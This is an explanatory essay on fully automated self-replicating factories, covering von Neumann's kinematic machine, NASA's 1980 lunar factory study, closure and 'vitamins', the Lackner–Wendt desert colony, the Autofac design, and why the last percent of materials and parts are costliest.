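# Fully automated self-replicating factories: what they would require, and why the last human tasks matter most

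## What is a self-replicating factory, and what does closure mean?

A self-replicating factory is a production system that makes a working copy of itself, including the machines that make its machines. Ordinary factories do not do this. When a carmaker wants a second plant, builders, toolmakers and chip manufacturers elsewhere supply what goes into it. A fully automated self-replicating factory would do their work too, without people. It would take in raw materials and energy and produce goods and, from time to time, another factory.

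Nobody has built a self-replicating factory. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle copy itself. In 1980, a small team at a ten-week NASA summer study sketched a factory that would build more of itself from lunar soil. The results, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), gave the subject much of its vocabulary. The attraction was exponential growth. A year before the study, a NASA working group had estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while 100 tons of self-copying machinery would need fewer than 20 (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

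Industry as a whole already makes more of itself, but people do part of the work at every stage, and their number grows slowly. AI forecasters took up the subject of self-replicating factories because, if AI can direct machines in all physical work, the number of workers no longer limits how fast machines can make more machines.

### What does not count

A factory can run without staff and still not replicate. *Feasibility*, the engineering section of the NASA report, distinguishes production, in which a machine turns inputs into useful output while staying unchanged itself, from replication, in which a machine makes a complete physical copy of itself. An unstaffed plant that makes razors only produces. A plant that makes robots doesn't necessarily replicate either. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe one that the Japanese firm FANUC planned to open near Lake Yamanaka, where robots would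 make other robots, overseen by 100 supervisors. To copy itself, that plant would also have to make its machine tools, computers, wiring and building.

It is also not enough for a robot to assemble another robot from parts that somebody else made. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. The first robot has in a sense reproduced, but whoever built the dormant robots did nearly all the work.

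Self-copying software has a similar weakness. A computer virus carries all the instructions for copying itself, and Freitas and Merkle take this as proof that an artificial thing can control its own copying completely. But the virus doesn't make the computer or the electricity it needs, and its control problem is easy because it runs on working hardware that copies digits exactly. A factory's control system has to deal with worn cutters and bad castings.

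Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that replication is a matter of degree, and that the degree depends on how much order the surroundings already contain. A claim that a machine copies itself therefore means little unless we know what it starts from. Their examples range from the fuse-inserting robot to an imaginary machine that could assemble its copy out of a plasma of mixed isotopes, with people in between. They estimate that a human genome holds about 10^10 bits of information, while specifying a 100 kg body atom by atom, starting from a random mixture of elements, would take about 10^28. An orderly environment, including food and breathable air, supplies the rest.

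### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

Von Neumann's machine is called "kinematic" because it moves about and picks up the loose parts it starts from. Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished book on the subject, gives the clearest account of the hardware in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969). A few kinds of part float in unlimited supply on an imaginary lake: switches and delays for computing, girders for structure, artificial muscles that move things, tools that join two parts, tools that cut them apart, and sensors that recognise each kind of part. The machine and its instruction tape are both made of these parts. The tape is a zigzag of girders in which an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for a 1 and a bare joint for a 0.

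Copying then goes as follows:

1. The machine reads an instruction from the tape, which names a part and the place where it belongs.
2. It picks up a floating part and tests it. If the part is of the wrong kind, the machine throws it back and tries another.
3. It joins the right part to the ones already in place, and goes on in this way until the body of a second machine is complete. That body has no instructions yet.
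4. It returns to its own tape and copies the marks onto a tape for the second machine, this time without acting on them.
5. It switches the second machine on.

The fourth step answers the objection that a machine that builds its own copy seems to need a full description of itself, which must include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata* avoids this regress by separating building from copying. A constructor, A, builds whatever its instructions describe; a copier, B, duplicates any tape; and a controller, C, runs A and then B. Together they form a machine D = A + B + C. D is given a tape, I(D), that describes D without any tape. The controller has A build a new D from the tape, has B copy the tape, and puts the copy into the new D. The result is identical to the original, including the tape. I(D) doesn't have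 to describe itself, because B copies the marks on it without interpreting them. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they both translate into proteins and duplicate, and von Neumann compared the tape to a gene.

With a small change, the machine can also make something other than copies of itself. If we replace I(D) with a tape that describes D plus some other object F, each round of copying produces a new machine and an F. A factory that makes both goods and more factories has the same basic logical structure.

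Another objection is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as a lathe is more complicated than the parts it makes. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, accepted this for simple machines but argued that a machine with enough parts can build its equal or something more complex. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if the machine used only a dozen or two simple kinds of part.

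Von Neumann showed that a machine can copy itself without logical contradiction, given the parts. He left the kinematic version informal. His rigorous proof concerns a different model, an endless chessboard on which each square can be in one of 29 states and a machine is a pattern of squares that builds a second pattern. Neither model deals with manufacturing. According to Freitas and Merkle, von Neumann set aside the question of energy, perhaps meaning to add a battery later, and never designed the kinematic machine in full. He told his audience that by assuming the parts, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He was thinking of how organisms come to have the molecules they have. For a factory, the missing half is mining, refining and machining.

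The NASA team planned to restore that half of the problem in stages. In Phase A of the programme in *Feasibility*, a robot arm would build a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, as in von Neumann's lake. The duplicate would then have to build another, to show that it could replicate too. In Phase B the robot would also make useful products. In Phase C it would receive only ingots, bars and sheets, and in Phase D only ores and soil. The team expected Phase D to be the hardest, but they expected Phase C to be much harder than the earlier phases, because the system would need machines to make parts and would have to make the parts for those machines too.

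### The kinds of closure

Closure is the extent to which a system supplies everything needed to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish three kinds. Matter closure means that the factory can make and assemble every material and part in it. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. Information closure means that it can command and control all the processes involved. A lunar factory that engineers on Earth control by radio could have matter and energy closure but lack information closure.

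According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, 100% closure requires a factory to make every component of itself and all the tools that make those components. The NASA team broke this requirement into three tests. An example is a factory that contains 1,000 ball bearings and is meant to copy itself within a year.

- **Qualitative closure:** can it make a bearing of that grade at all?
- **Quantitative closure:** can it make all 1,000, or does it run short at 600?
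- **Throughput closure:** can it finish them within the year, while the same machines also have other parts to make?

When the factory cannot make a part, or cannot make enough of it, the designers add machines. When the factory is too slow, they can also redesign a machine or allow more time for the copy. Every added machine has parts of its own, so the designers have to repeat the tests with those parts included.

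Full closure means that the factory needs nothing that people outside it make or do. It can use iron ore from the ground, but it cannot depend on deliveries of steel bars from a staffed mill. The factory is still an open system in the physicist's sense, because it takes in ore and sunlight and releases waste heat and slag, but it gathers and manages these flows itself. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that a system that exchanged no energy, matter or information with its surroundings could not copy itself without violating the laws of thermodynamics.

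### Vitamins, seeds and doubling times

Most designs stop short of full closure and import a few parts they cannot make, such as microchips or precision bearings. These parts are called vitamins, because people can likewise reproduce themselves but must get vitamin C from their food. Freitas and Gilbreath cite studies of space manufacturing that found 90–96% closure attainable, though those studies looked at factories that made products, not copies of themselves. The NASA team preferred to measure imports by dividing the mass of outside supplies by the mass of everything the system needs to replicate. Mass is easy to add up, but it understates dependence, since a controller chip weighs only a few grams and the machine around it cannot run without it.

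The seed is the initial set of machines from which a self-replicating system grows. The NASA team's seed had a mass of 100 tons. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues calculate in *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) that as little as 12 tonnes, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could start a self-expanding industry there. Their equipment could not fully replicate itself at first but would progress towards full closure, so a seed does not have to be closed when it lands.

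Doubling time is how long a system takes to double its productive capacity. A 100-ton seed that makes another 100 tons of its own machinery in a year has a doubling time of one year. The NASA team chose one year as a trial value rather than deriving it from the speed of the machines.

### Parts and labour

The remaining terms measure human work. Residual labour is the number of human hours still needed per unit of output, and the automation share is the fraction of the original hours that machines have replaced. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese government study from the 1970s that proposed a metalworking factory with a crew of 10 instead of about 750 workers. If output and working hours stayed the same, the automation share would be about 98.7%, and a product that once took 75 hours of work in the plant would take one. The crew of 10 was only a goal, and the study's goals even included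 "self-reproduction".

Closure of parts and closure of labour are different measures, and a factory can do well on one and badly on the other. Ford's River Rouge complex, begun outside Detroit in 1918, took in iron ore, limestone and coal and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% parts closure in making cars, though it did not build copies of itself. But it employed tens of thousands of people. The Japanese design would have hardly anyone on the floor, but as a metalworking shop it would have to buy many things, including steel and computers.

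Some definitions of self-replication don't require a factory to supply its own labour. Freitas and Merkle call an economy self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, whether people or computers control it, and Freitas and Gilbreath allow that people might live in the lunar factory and help it reproduce. This is reasonable for asking whether the machinery can be copied, but it obscures how labour limits growth. A factory that needs people for each copy can multiply only as long as there are people to staff the copies.

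A factory with no staff can still depend on human work through the parts it imports. If it buys chips, for example, it depends on the people who run the chip plant, make that plant's equipment and purify its chemicals. The embodied labour in a product is all the human hours behind it, including those spent on its materials, parts, energy and machines. The factory's residual labour, which is counted only within its own gates, is zero, but everything it makes still contains embodied labour.

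## What would such a factory have to contain?

The most detailed published answer is the lunar factory in NASA's 1980 summer study. Its 100-ton seed would make another 100 tons of its own components a year. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for a factory that would supply all its own energy, materials and parts, including computer chips, but not necessarily all the information it needed.

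The team started with a mass of a hundred tons, then worked out whether a plausible set of machines would fit within it. That was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and NASA's administrator had already used the figure in public.

### From the pit to the warehouse

After landing, robots put up a small solar array and three radio beacons, which the mobile machines use to find their positions. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, level the ground. Five paving robots then use focused sunlight to melt the soil into flat slabs of basalt, and the rest of the factory goes up on top. This takes the whole first year. The finished factory is a disk 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells.

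The mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the disk and haul the soil to the chemical plant. The plant sorts the mineral grains electrically and leaches them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. It also has to make its own reagents, including sulphuric and nitric acid. Robots dump the leftover slag along the inner edge of the pit and can later pave over it to expand the factory.

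The fabrication plant turns the refined materials into parts, and a warehouse stores the parts so that a stoppage in one process doesn't immediately halt the others. Assembly robots fit the parts together and inspect the result. Mobile robots then carry the finished units to wherever they are needed to repair an old machine or build a new one.

A computer at the centre, partly buried to protect it from radiation, schedules all of this through smaller computers in each section. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. The computer would also have to respond to breakdowns that nobody had foreseen, which is harder than storing the description.

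Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for the seed:

| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Position beacons | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–20 |
| Warehouse | 1 | 10 |
| Transport vehicles | 1 | 6 |
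| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 |
| Computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | supplies the rest |
| **Total** | **63–146** | **470–11,500** |

Chemical processing takes at least four-fifths of the power at the low end of the range and nearly all of it at the high end. The totals leave out the chip plant, which the team put at 3 tons in one passage and 7 tons in another. Freitas and Zachary call the figures "only crude estimates", and the width of the ranges supports that description.

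The team planned for 1.7 megawatts. To supply that, the canopy would have to deliver about 150 watts per square metre, roughly a ninth of the sunlight that falls on it, which is a modest demand on solar cells. Darkness is a bigger problem, since night on the Moon lasts about two weeks. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes nuclear fission instead, with reactors made from lunar resources, because it would run day and night. The NASA team had considered a nuclear plant for a second, much larger design, which might have needed gigawatts, but rejected it as too heavy and too hard for the factory to replicate.

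### A million parts from four processes

The team kept the fabrication plant as simple as they could. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, the appendix of the NASA report on this plant (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), industry uses perhaps 300 distinct ways of making parts. The team thought a seed could probably manage with four:

- **Plaster casting** shapes most of the parts. A robot presses a pattern into wet plaster, or carves the shape if it has no pattern, and molten aluminium fills the mould.
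- **Laser machining** cuts, welds and polishes the parts that casting leaves too rough, perhaps a tenth of the total.
- **Vapour deposition** condenses metal into thin sheets for mirrors and solar cells. The laser can also slice the sheets into wire.
- **Extrusion** draws molten basalt into thread, which insulates the wire.

Even these four bring complications. Plaster needs water, which would boil away in a vacuum, so the casting robot has to work in a chamber filled with nitrogen. Iron would need moulds of heat-resistant cement, and basalt would need iron moulds.

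To see whether one casting robot could keep up, the team assumed that a typical part weighs 0.1 kg, so a 100-ton seed contains a million parts. They also assumed that a tenth of a one-square-metre casting bay is usable, enough for 100 parts per batch. To make a million parts in a year, the robot would have to cast 10,000 batches, or one every 52 minutes, which leaves about 30 seconds to mould each part. The team thought this feasible because most parts would be simple or have a pattern ready.

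If the seed contains on average 1,000 copies of each kind of part, it has about 1,000 kinds, and a library of patterns with one sample of each weighs only 100 kg. But the team assumed the 1,000 copies rather than counting them. An estimate of 1,000 kinds looks optimistic for a system that includes vehicles, an acid works and a chip plant, since a single car has 3,000 to 4,500 parts, counting duplicates.

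The machining estimate has firmer support, because the team could compare it with equipment then in use. One computer-controlled machine tool of the time performed 174 operations on a metal block in 43 minutes. If 100,000 of the seed's parts needed 20 operations each, that machine could finish them in 0.94 years. But an automated Lockheed system that the team cites as a model made parts correctly in only five out of six attempts, so a factory with no staff would have to catch and remake about one part in six by itself.

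The team acknowledged that it had not proved parts closure. To do so, it would have had to list every part in the seed, down to the screws, washers and springs, and show that the fabrication plant could make each one in the right quantity within a year. No such list existed. The team estimated that compiling and analysing one would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system. Freitas and Merkle report that the whole summer study took about 10,000 hours.

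Instead, they argued from categories of parts. Complicated machines on Earth consist largely of bolts, shafts, gaskets, springs, hoses and similar parts, so if the four processes can make every category, the factory can plausibly make itself. But a factory that can make some kind of hose can't necessarily make one that survives hot acid. Hoses and gaskets on Earth also usually contain rubber or plastic, which none of the four processes produces.

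### Five hundred seeds, or several thousand

If the factory does work, how fast does it multiply? In the simplest case each seed builds one copy of itself a year, after a first year spent on setting up. If T is the number of working years since landing and N is the number of seeds, then

T = 1 + log₂ N.

After ten working years, the number of seeds, N, is 2⁹, or 512, and together they can make 51,200 tons a year. The report also prints a formula for output, 100 log₂ N, which would give only 900 tons. It appears to be a misprint for 100 N, which matches the report's table. In the table, the ten working years take up twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle at night.

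Seeds can multiply faster if they cooperate. Two seeds that build separate copies both finish after a year. If they build one copy together, they finish it in six months, and it can then help with the next. For the best case, in which every existing seed works on each new one, the team gave the formula

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

Ten years then yields 12,367 seeds and more than 1.2 million tons a year. However, the formula seems to leave out the set-up year. Its first term covers only the year a single seed needs to build a second, so the set-up year should be added to it. The error appears early in the team's table, which lists one seed at the end of the first year and four at the end of the second, although a single seed needs that whole second year to make one copy. With the set-up year added, ten years yields about 4,550 seeds.

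Even that is an upper limit for this way of working. By the end, 4,550 factories would together have to finish a new 100-ton factory every two hours, with no delay for transport between them. Neither formula allows for repairs or output for customers. Space also limits growth. Two members of the summer study calculated that a factory with neighbours on every side can no longer double, so growth continues only around the edge of the field. The team hoped that better transport channels through the field would delay this.

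### A colony in the desert

A factory on Earth would have air, water and gravity, and people could reach it when it broke down. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a solar-powered colony of small robots, called auxons after the Greek word for "grow", that would spread across a desert and build itself from the topsoil. Freitas and Merkle describe the auxons as 10 to 30 cm in size, with about one for every ten square metres, running on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks. Some would dig, some would carry soil to electric furnaces, and others would shape the metal or assemble new robots and solar panels. Long kilns would bake more track. The population would double every three to six months.

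The most developed part of the proposal is the chemistry. Lackner and Wendt wanted to avoid anything scarce, which ruled out the fluorine compounds that the aluminium industry and the NASA design both rely on. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, explains the cycle they chose:

1. Silicon goes into a furnace with the soil. It pulls the oxygen away from iron, magnesium, sodium and potassium, and turns into quartz.
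2. Carbon pulls the oxygen away from the quartz, which gives back the silicon along with carbon monoxide.
3. Hydrogen turns the carbon monoxide into carbon and water.
4. Electricity splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen.

Carbon also frees the aluminium. After an initial supply of silicon and carbon, the system recycles everything it needs to keep the process going. However, it needs furnaces at up to 2,300 °C. Companies avoid such methods because they use so much energy, but Lackner and Wendt reasoned that a colony that builds its own solar panels could supply enough.

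Freitas and Merkle are not convinced by Lackner and Wendt's process, because hydrogen leaks readily at these temperatures and can explode in air, and other designers have preferred acid leaching, which runs cooler, wastes less heat and gives purer products. They also point out that Lackner and Wendt never worked out what elements the robots, furnaces, sensors and chip plant would contain, so nobody can tell whether the ten common elements the process extracts are enough.

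The plans for the machines are even sketchier. Lackner told Bass that industry already had close equivalents of all the automated steps required, and gave the example of cars made almost entirely by robots in 16 hours. But those robots mostly do assembly, and suppliers make many of the parts. Lackner and Wendt worked out the materials but took most of the manufacturing for granted, whereas von Neumann had assumed the parts were available and worked out how to put them together.

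Their ideas about control and repair differ sharply from NASA's. The colony has no central computer. Each robot is cheap and simple and responds only to what happens around it, and when one breaks down, another tows it to a furnace for recycling. A radio signal could shut off the solar panels if the colony got out of control.

Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover North America in ten years if it doubled every six months. But ten years allows only twenty doublings, which would take the colony to about 5,600 square kilometres. Covering the continent at that rate would take about 16 years.

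### A machine shop in a box

At the other extreme, the Autofac, a more recent design that an engineer posted online, does no mining or refining. It is a metal box one metre on a side that weighs about 50 kg and contains robot arms and miniature machine tools. An AI model in a distant data centre runs it and can request human help when it can't proceed. The owner puts in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and about five weeks later has a second Autofac and a can of scrap.

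The five-week figure is a rough estimate. The designer estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build all the equipment of a machine shop. Tools at one-fifth scale do the job five times as fast, because the cutter moves at the same speed over a shorter distance. Working around the clock makes the job another four times faster. Robot arms are clumsier than people, so he then doubles the time, which gives a tenth of a year.

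By weight, he expects the inputs to be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including the electronics. That last 2%, the "vitamins", comes to about a kilogram per machine. The Autofacs would later build windmills and a steel mill, so that only the vitamins would have to come from outside. He imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic within about three years. They would need a million tons of vitamins, most of it presumably made by industries that still employ people.

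Engineers and other readers raised several objections, and the designer answered many of them.

Cutting tools wear out quickly, and modern shops use carbide bits that an Autofac couldn't make. It would use hardened steel instead, as machinists did a century ago. The machine could soften a worn tool, cut a new edge and harden it again. A critic objected that the steel used for such tools also contains uncommon metals.

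Industry uses an enormous number of standard alloys, and motors need special steel in thin insulated layers. The designer thinks a handful of materials will do because the machine doesn't have to be the best of its kind, just as four sizes of screw can replace the thousands on sale. He said he was unsure which alloys he would need.

**Lost efficiency.** Manufacturers use plastic housings and carbide tools because they are cheaper overall. A design without them will need more work and material for the same output, so it is unclear why it should beat ordinary industry. He answered that the design is simplified to shorten the copying time. The Autofac only has to make things worth more than what it consumes; beyond that, he would rather it copied itself quickly than worked efficiently.

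**Precision.** If each generation of machines is slightly less accurate than the last, later generations will soon fail. History suggests this can be prevented, because toolmakers worked out between about 1750 and 1840 how to make accurate tools with less accurate ones. An Autofac would have to apply some of their methods at every generation.

His answer on efficiency is the least secure. It works if a simplified machine still copies itself fast enough to make up for being worse at everything else, but that depends on a five-week estimate that no prototype has tested. One critic's experience also counts against it. His former employer had spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Production often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still had to deal with the interruptions.

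### Is the whole economy the smallest system that works?

The Autofac's designer starts from the claim that nothing smaller than the entire economy can physically reproduce itself. This seems about right for modern industry so far. No company makes all of its own steel, machine tools and chips, along with the equipment for making them.

But the economy's ability to reproduce itself only shows that a system of that size is large enough. The economy also makes many things that its machinery could do without. One reader pointed out that an economy with no pianos, piano factories or piano teachers would still reproduce itself, and the same goes for most consumer goods. Products that the machinery does use, such as plastics and special alloys, are harder to remove, because removing one usually means accepting a worse substitute somewhere.

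Freitas and Gilbreath cite an argument that some smaller set must exist. All existing machines are made from a finite number of kinds of parts, a finite number of operations can make those parts, and a still smaller number of machines can perform those operations. This is correct, but a finite list may still be nearly as long as the list for the whole economy. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

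The designs suggest that a factory's minimum size depends on equipment that works poorly when it is too small. The NASA team's adviser put the smallest practical acid-leach plant at about a ton. The Autofac's designer guesses that a steelmaker has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, because smaller batches lose heat too quickly. A mill of that size could supply about 15,000 Autofacs. The Autofac can weigh as little as 50 kg only because its steel is made elsewhere. The smallest sensible system that included the mill would weigh hundreds of tons, even without a chip plant.

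### A checklist

Freitas and Gilbreath list eleven functions that such a factory needs. It must mine minerals, extract materials, make parts, build subassemblies and assemble machines. It must also transport, inspect, store and repair things, control every process and power it all. A designer has to check that each function achieves qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure.

Even one slow type of machine can limit a whole factory's output. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) tests a published design for starting industry in space with its 3D printers slowed from 0.5 to 0.1 kg an hour. Output falls by four-fifths, and each kilogram takes five times as much energy to produce because the rest of the equipment draws as much power as before.

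The list of eleven leaves several needs implicit:

- **Tools and consumables.** Cutters, moulds, furnace linings and lubricants wear out or get used up much sooner than machines do. A factory that can copy all its machines but not its drill bits will stop within weeks.
- **Measurement.** Inspection depends on gauges and sensors, which drift. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* includes them among the things that an unattended industry would have to renew, and warns that surplus steel can't stand in for missing electronics or actuators.
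- **Waste.** The factory has to put its slag somewhere and recover scarce reagents. In the NASA design, the water and plaster in used moulds go back into new ones.
- **Spare parts.** Replacements compete with growth. If machines last ten years, 100 tons of them need about 10 tons of new parts and machines a year, and if they last two years, about 50.
- **The site.** Foundations, tracks and shelter have to grow along with the machinery.

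The three designs cover these functions very unevenly:

| Function | NASA lunar factory | Lackner and Wendt's colony | Autofac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Robots strip-mine lunar soil | Robots scrape up topsoil | Outside suppliers |
| Refining | Acid leaching | Carbon and silicon at high heat | None at first, later a steel mill |
| Energy | Solar canopy | Solar panels | Outside supply, later windmills |
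| Making parts | Four processes, no full parts list | Left to existing methods | Miniature machine tools |
| Cutting tools | Mostly replaced by a laser | Not worked out | Reground hardened steel |
| Measurement | Inspection robots and lasers | Simple local sensors | Traditional toolmaking methods |
| Electronics | Chip plant of 3 to 7 tons | Silicon from soil, no plant design | Imported |
| Control | Central computer, or people on Earth | Local reflexes | Distant data centre, with human help |
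| Waste | Landfill, with some recycling | Furnaces recycle broken robots | Someone takes it away |
| Repair | Warehouse and mobile robots | Replacement of whole robots | No detailed plan |

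## Why do the last few percent of materials and parts cost the most?

A factory can make most of its own mass from a handful of common elements with a few ordinary processes. The rest takes far more work. Some elements are so scarce that the factory has to process enormous amounts of soil to get them. Some parts need special machines, which contain further kinds of parts that the factory also has to make.

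### The extraction ratio

Freitas and Zachary measured scarcity with an extraction ratio: the mass of soil that a factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of new factory. For element n the ratio is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the refinery recovers. Suppose an element makes up 1% of the factory and 0.001% of the soil, and the refinery recovers 93% of it. Then

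R = 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.00001) ≈ 1,075.

To get enough of one scarce element, the factory has to process about 1,075 kg of soil for every kilogram of its own mass. A 100-ton seed factory would need more than 100,000 tons of soil to get one ton of the element. At the 4,000 tons a year the NASA team planned to process, this would take about 27 years.

A factory needs many elements, but it can extract them one after another from the same soil, so the ratio for the whole factory is the highest of the individual ratios. If each element needed its own batch of soil, the ratios would add up instead. Freitas and Zachary assumed the first arrangement, which requires less soil. They also assumed 93% recovery for every element, which seems generous for those present at a few parts per million.

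They then worked out how much lunar soil three different mixes of elements would require:

| Mix of elements | Number of elements | Ratio needed for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 |
| Average US use of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 |
| US industrial materials, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 |

All three mixes pass 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14.

### Why the closure curve flattens

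If a factory processes R kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own mass, it gets all it needs of every element whose ratio Rₙ is R or less. It gets only the fraction R/Rₙ of what it needs of each scarcer element. Adding up these amounts gives the factory's closure for that value of R.

Suppose that the other 99% of the factory in the example above consists of elements with ratios of 2 or less. Two kilograms of soil are then enough for 99% closure, but 99.5% takes about 540 kg and 100% takes 1,075 kg.

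The curve has this shape because an extra kilogram of soil helps only if it contains something the factory still lacks. Six elements (oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium, calcium and magnesium) make up about 90% of lunar soil, so at first nearly all the soil is useful. Once the factory has enough of those six, it discards almost everything it digs up and keeps only the traces of other elements it still needs.

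Freitas and Zachary concluded that it may well be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the remaining 5–10% as "vitamins". They wrote that the last part of closure takes 10 to 10,000 times more raw material. That is somewhat overstated, since their own ratios imply about 3 to 1,500 times more, but their advice holds over most of that range.

Processing more soil also takes more energy and machinery. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* applies the same formula to a plant that extracts 100 tons of water a year from icy soil. If the soil is 1% ice instead of 5%, the plant needs 12,500 tons of soil a year instead of 2,500. The energy per kilogram of water roughly triples, from 3.2 to 9.9 kWh, because the plant has to heat more soil.

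For the 84-element mix, the NASA team's refinery would need about 75 years to process enough soil for one copy. A refinery 75 times as large could do it in a year, but it would weigh more than 1,000 tons, and the factory would have to copy the refinery too. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the team's appendix on refining, gives a range of 100 to 1,000 years for a factory that extracts all 84 elements from lunar or asteroid material.

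A factory that cannot import anything has to do without most of the rare elements, so the team cut its list of elements to 18. They aimed to process about 40 tonnes of soil for each tonne of useful material. They thought the factory would run short of hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine if it processed less than 10 tonnes, and could not get through the soil within a year if it needed more than 100.

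Even at an extraction ratio of 40, there is barely enough hydrogen. The soil for one copy contains about 200 kg of it. Water, ammonia, acids and other chemicals take 190 kg, which leaves 5% for leaks. But this assumes the refinery recovers all the hydrogen. At 93% recovery, it would get only 186 kg, slightly less than it needs. With leaks included, the extraction ratio for hydrogen is about 43. This is close to the whole design's ratio of 45, so hydrogen is probably the element that sets that ratio. The team suggested several solutions, including mining soil richer in hydrogen, taking longer than a year, or importing a little hydrogen from Earth.

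An extraction ratio therefore depends on the site as well as the design, and a factory on Earth could do much better than these figures. Copper ore, for example, is roughly a hundred times as rich in copper as average rock. But no single mine supplies every element, so a factory on Earth would dig less but have to transport materials between mines.

### A parts list that keeps growing

Parts are a different problem, because making one kind can require others. To make a ball bearing, a factory needs a grinding machine, which contains a motor, a spindle and an abrasive wheel. If these are not already on the parts list, the designer has to add them and then work out which machines will make them.

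Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind calls for m new kinds on average. The first round of checking adds 1,000m kinds, the next adds 1,000m², and so on. If m is less than 1, the total is

1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − m).

| New kinds per kind (m) | Final number of kinds | Rounds needed to find 99% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 43 |
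| 0.99 | 100,000 | 458 |
| 1 or more | no limit | never |

Freitas and Zachary state that m must be below 1, but they do not estimate m for any real machine. The table shows that an estimate would matter because small improvements have large effects when m is close to 1. For example, cutting m from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the final list.

The formula treats m as constant, but m should fall as the list grows, because a new machine is more likely to use parts that are already listed. A real list also can't grow forever, and at worst it grows until it includes most of the industrial economy.

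The NASA team never followed this procedure through for parts, but they did for chemicals. For example, the seed needs at most about 4 kg of boron, for its electronics. Extracting the boron takes sodium carbonate and sulphuric acid, and recovering the sodium and sulphur afterwards takes calcium chloride. Purifying the boron takes chlorine. Making the sulphuric acid takes a catalyst, normally platinum or a vanadium compound, both of which are rare on the Moon.

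The chain stops there because the factory can meet the remaining needs with things it already has. The mineral that supplies fluorine also supplies chlorine, and iron oxide can replace the platinum. The team ended with 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 other chemicals.

Designers can lower m for parts in much the same way. If every machine uses the same few screws, bearings and motors, a new machine adds few new kinds. General-purpose machines help too. A lathe can make shafts for pumps, robots and other lathes, whereas a machine that makes only one kind of spring adds all its own parts just to produce that spring. But a general-purpose machine is usually slower at any one job than a specialised one, so a factory that relies on it may be able to make every part but not enough of them in time.

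Changes to the design also affect one another. Freitas and Merkle compare the design process to writing a sentence that correctly states how many times it uses each letter. Correcting one number changes the letters in the sentence, which can make other numbers wrong.

A short list of parts is still not enough, because machines wear out parts as they work. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives a related condition for quantities. In a simple case, if making a ton of parts wears out half a ton, the factory has to make two tons for every ton it gains. If making a ton wears out a ton or more, the factory never gains any, even if it can make every part.

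### What simplicity costs

Using fewer elements, alloys and kinds of parts makes closure easier, but the machines usually get worse. Sometimes the substitute process uses more energy. The usual ways of making nitric acid need either platinum or natural deposits of nitrates, so the NASA team fell back on passing nitrogen and oxygen through an electric arc. At best this converts 2.5% of the gas, and industry avoids it because it wastes so much power.

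Machines made from cruder materials sometimes have to be heavier. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, expect the first machines built on the Moon to be made of crude mixed alloys. They assume these machines would have to be 2.5 times as heavy as imported ones to do the same work.

Heavier machines take longer to copy themselves. One of Metzger and colleagues' large 3D printers weighs 300 kg. If it prints 0.1 kg an hour and has power 70% of the time, it needs about six months to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues give about three months, which does not match these inputs. A printer 2.5 times as heavy would need about 15 months at the same rate.

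A factory grows only if it makes machines faster than they wear out. A factory that needs 2.5 years to make its own mass in machines replaces 40% of itself each year. If the machines last only two years, it loses 50% a year and shrinks. Simpler machines may wear out sooner, so a designer can simplify them only so far before the factory can no longer replace itself, even if it can make all its own materials and parts.

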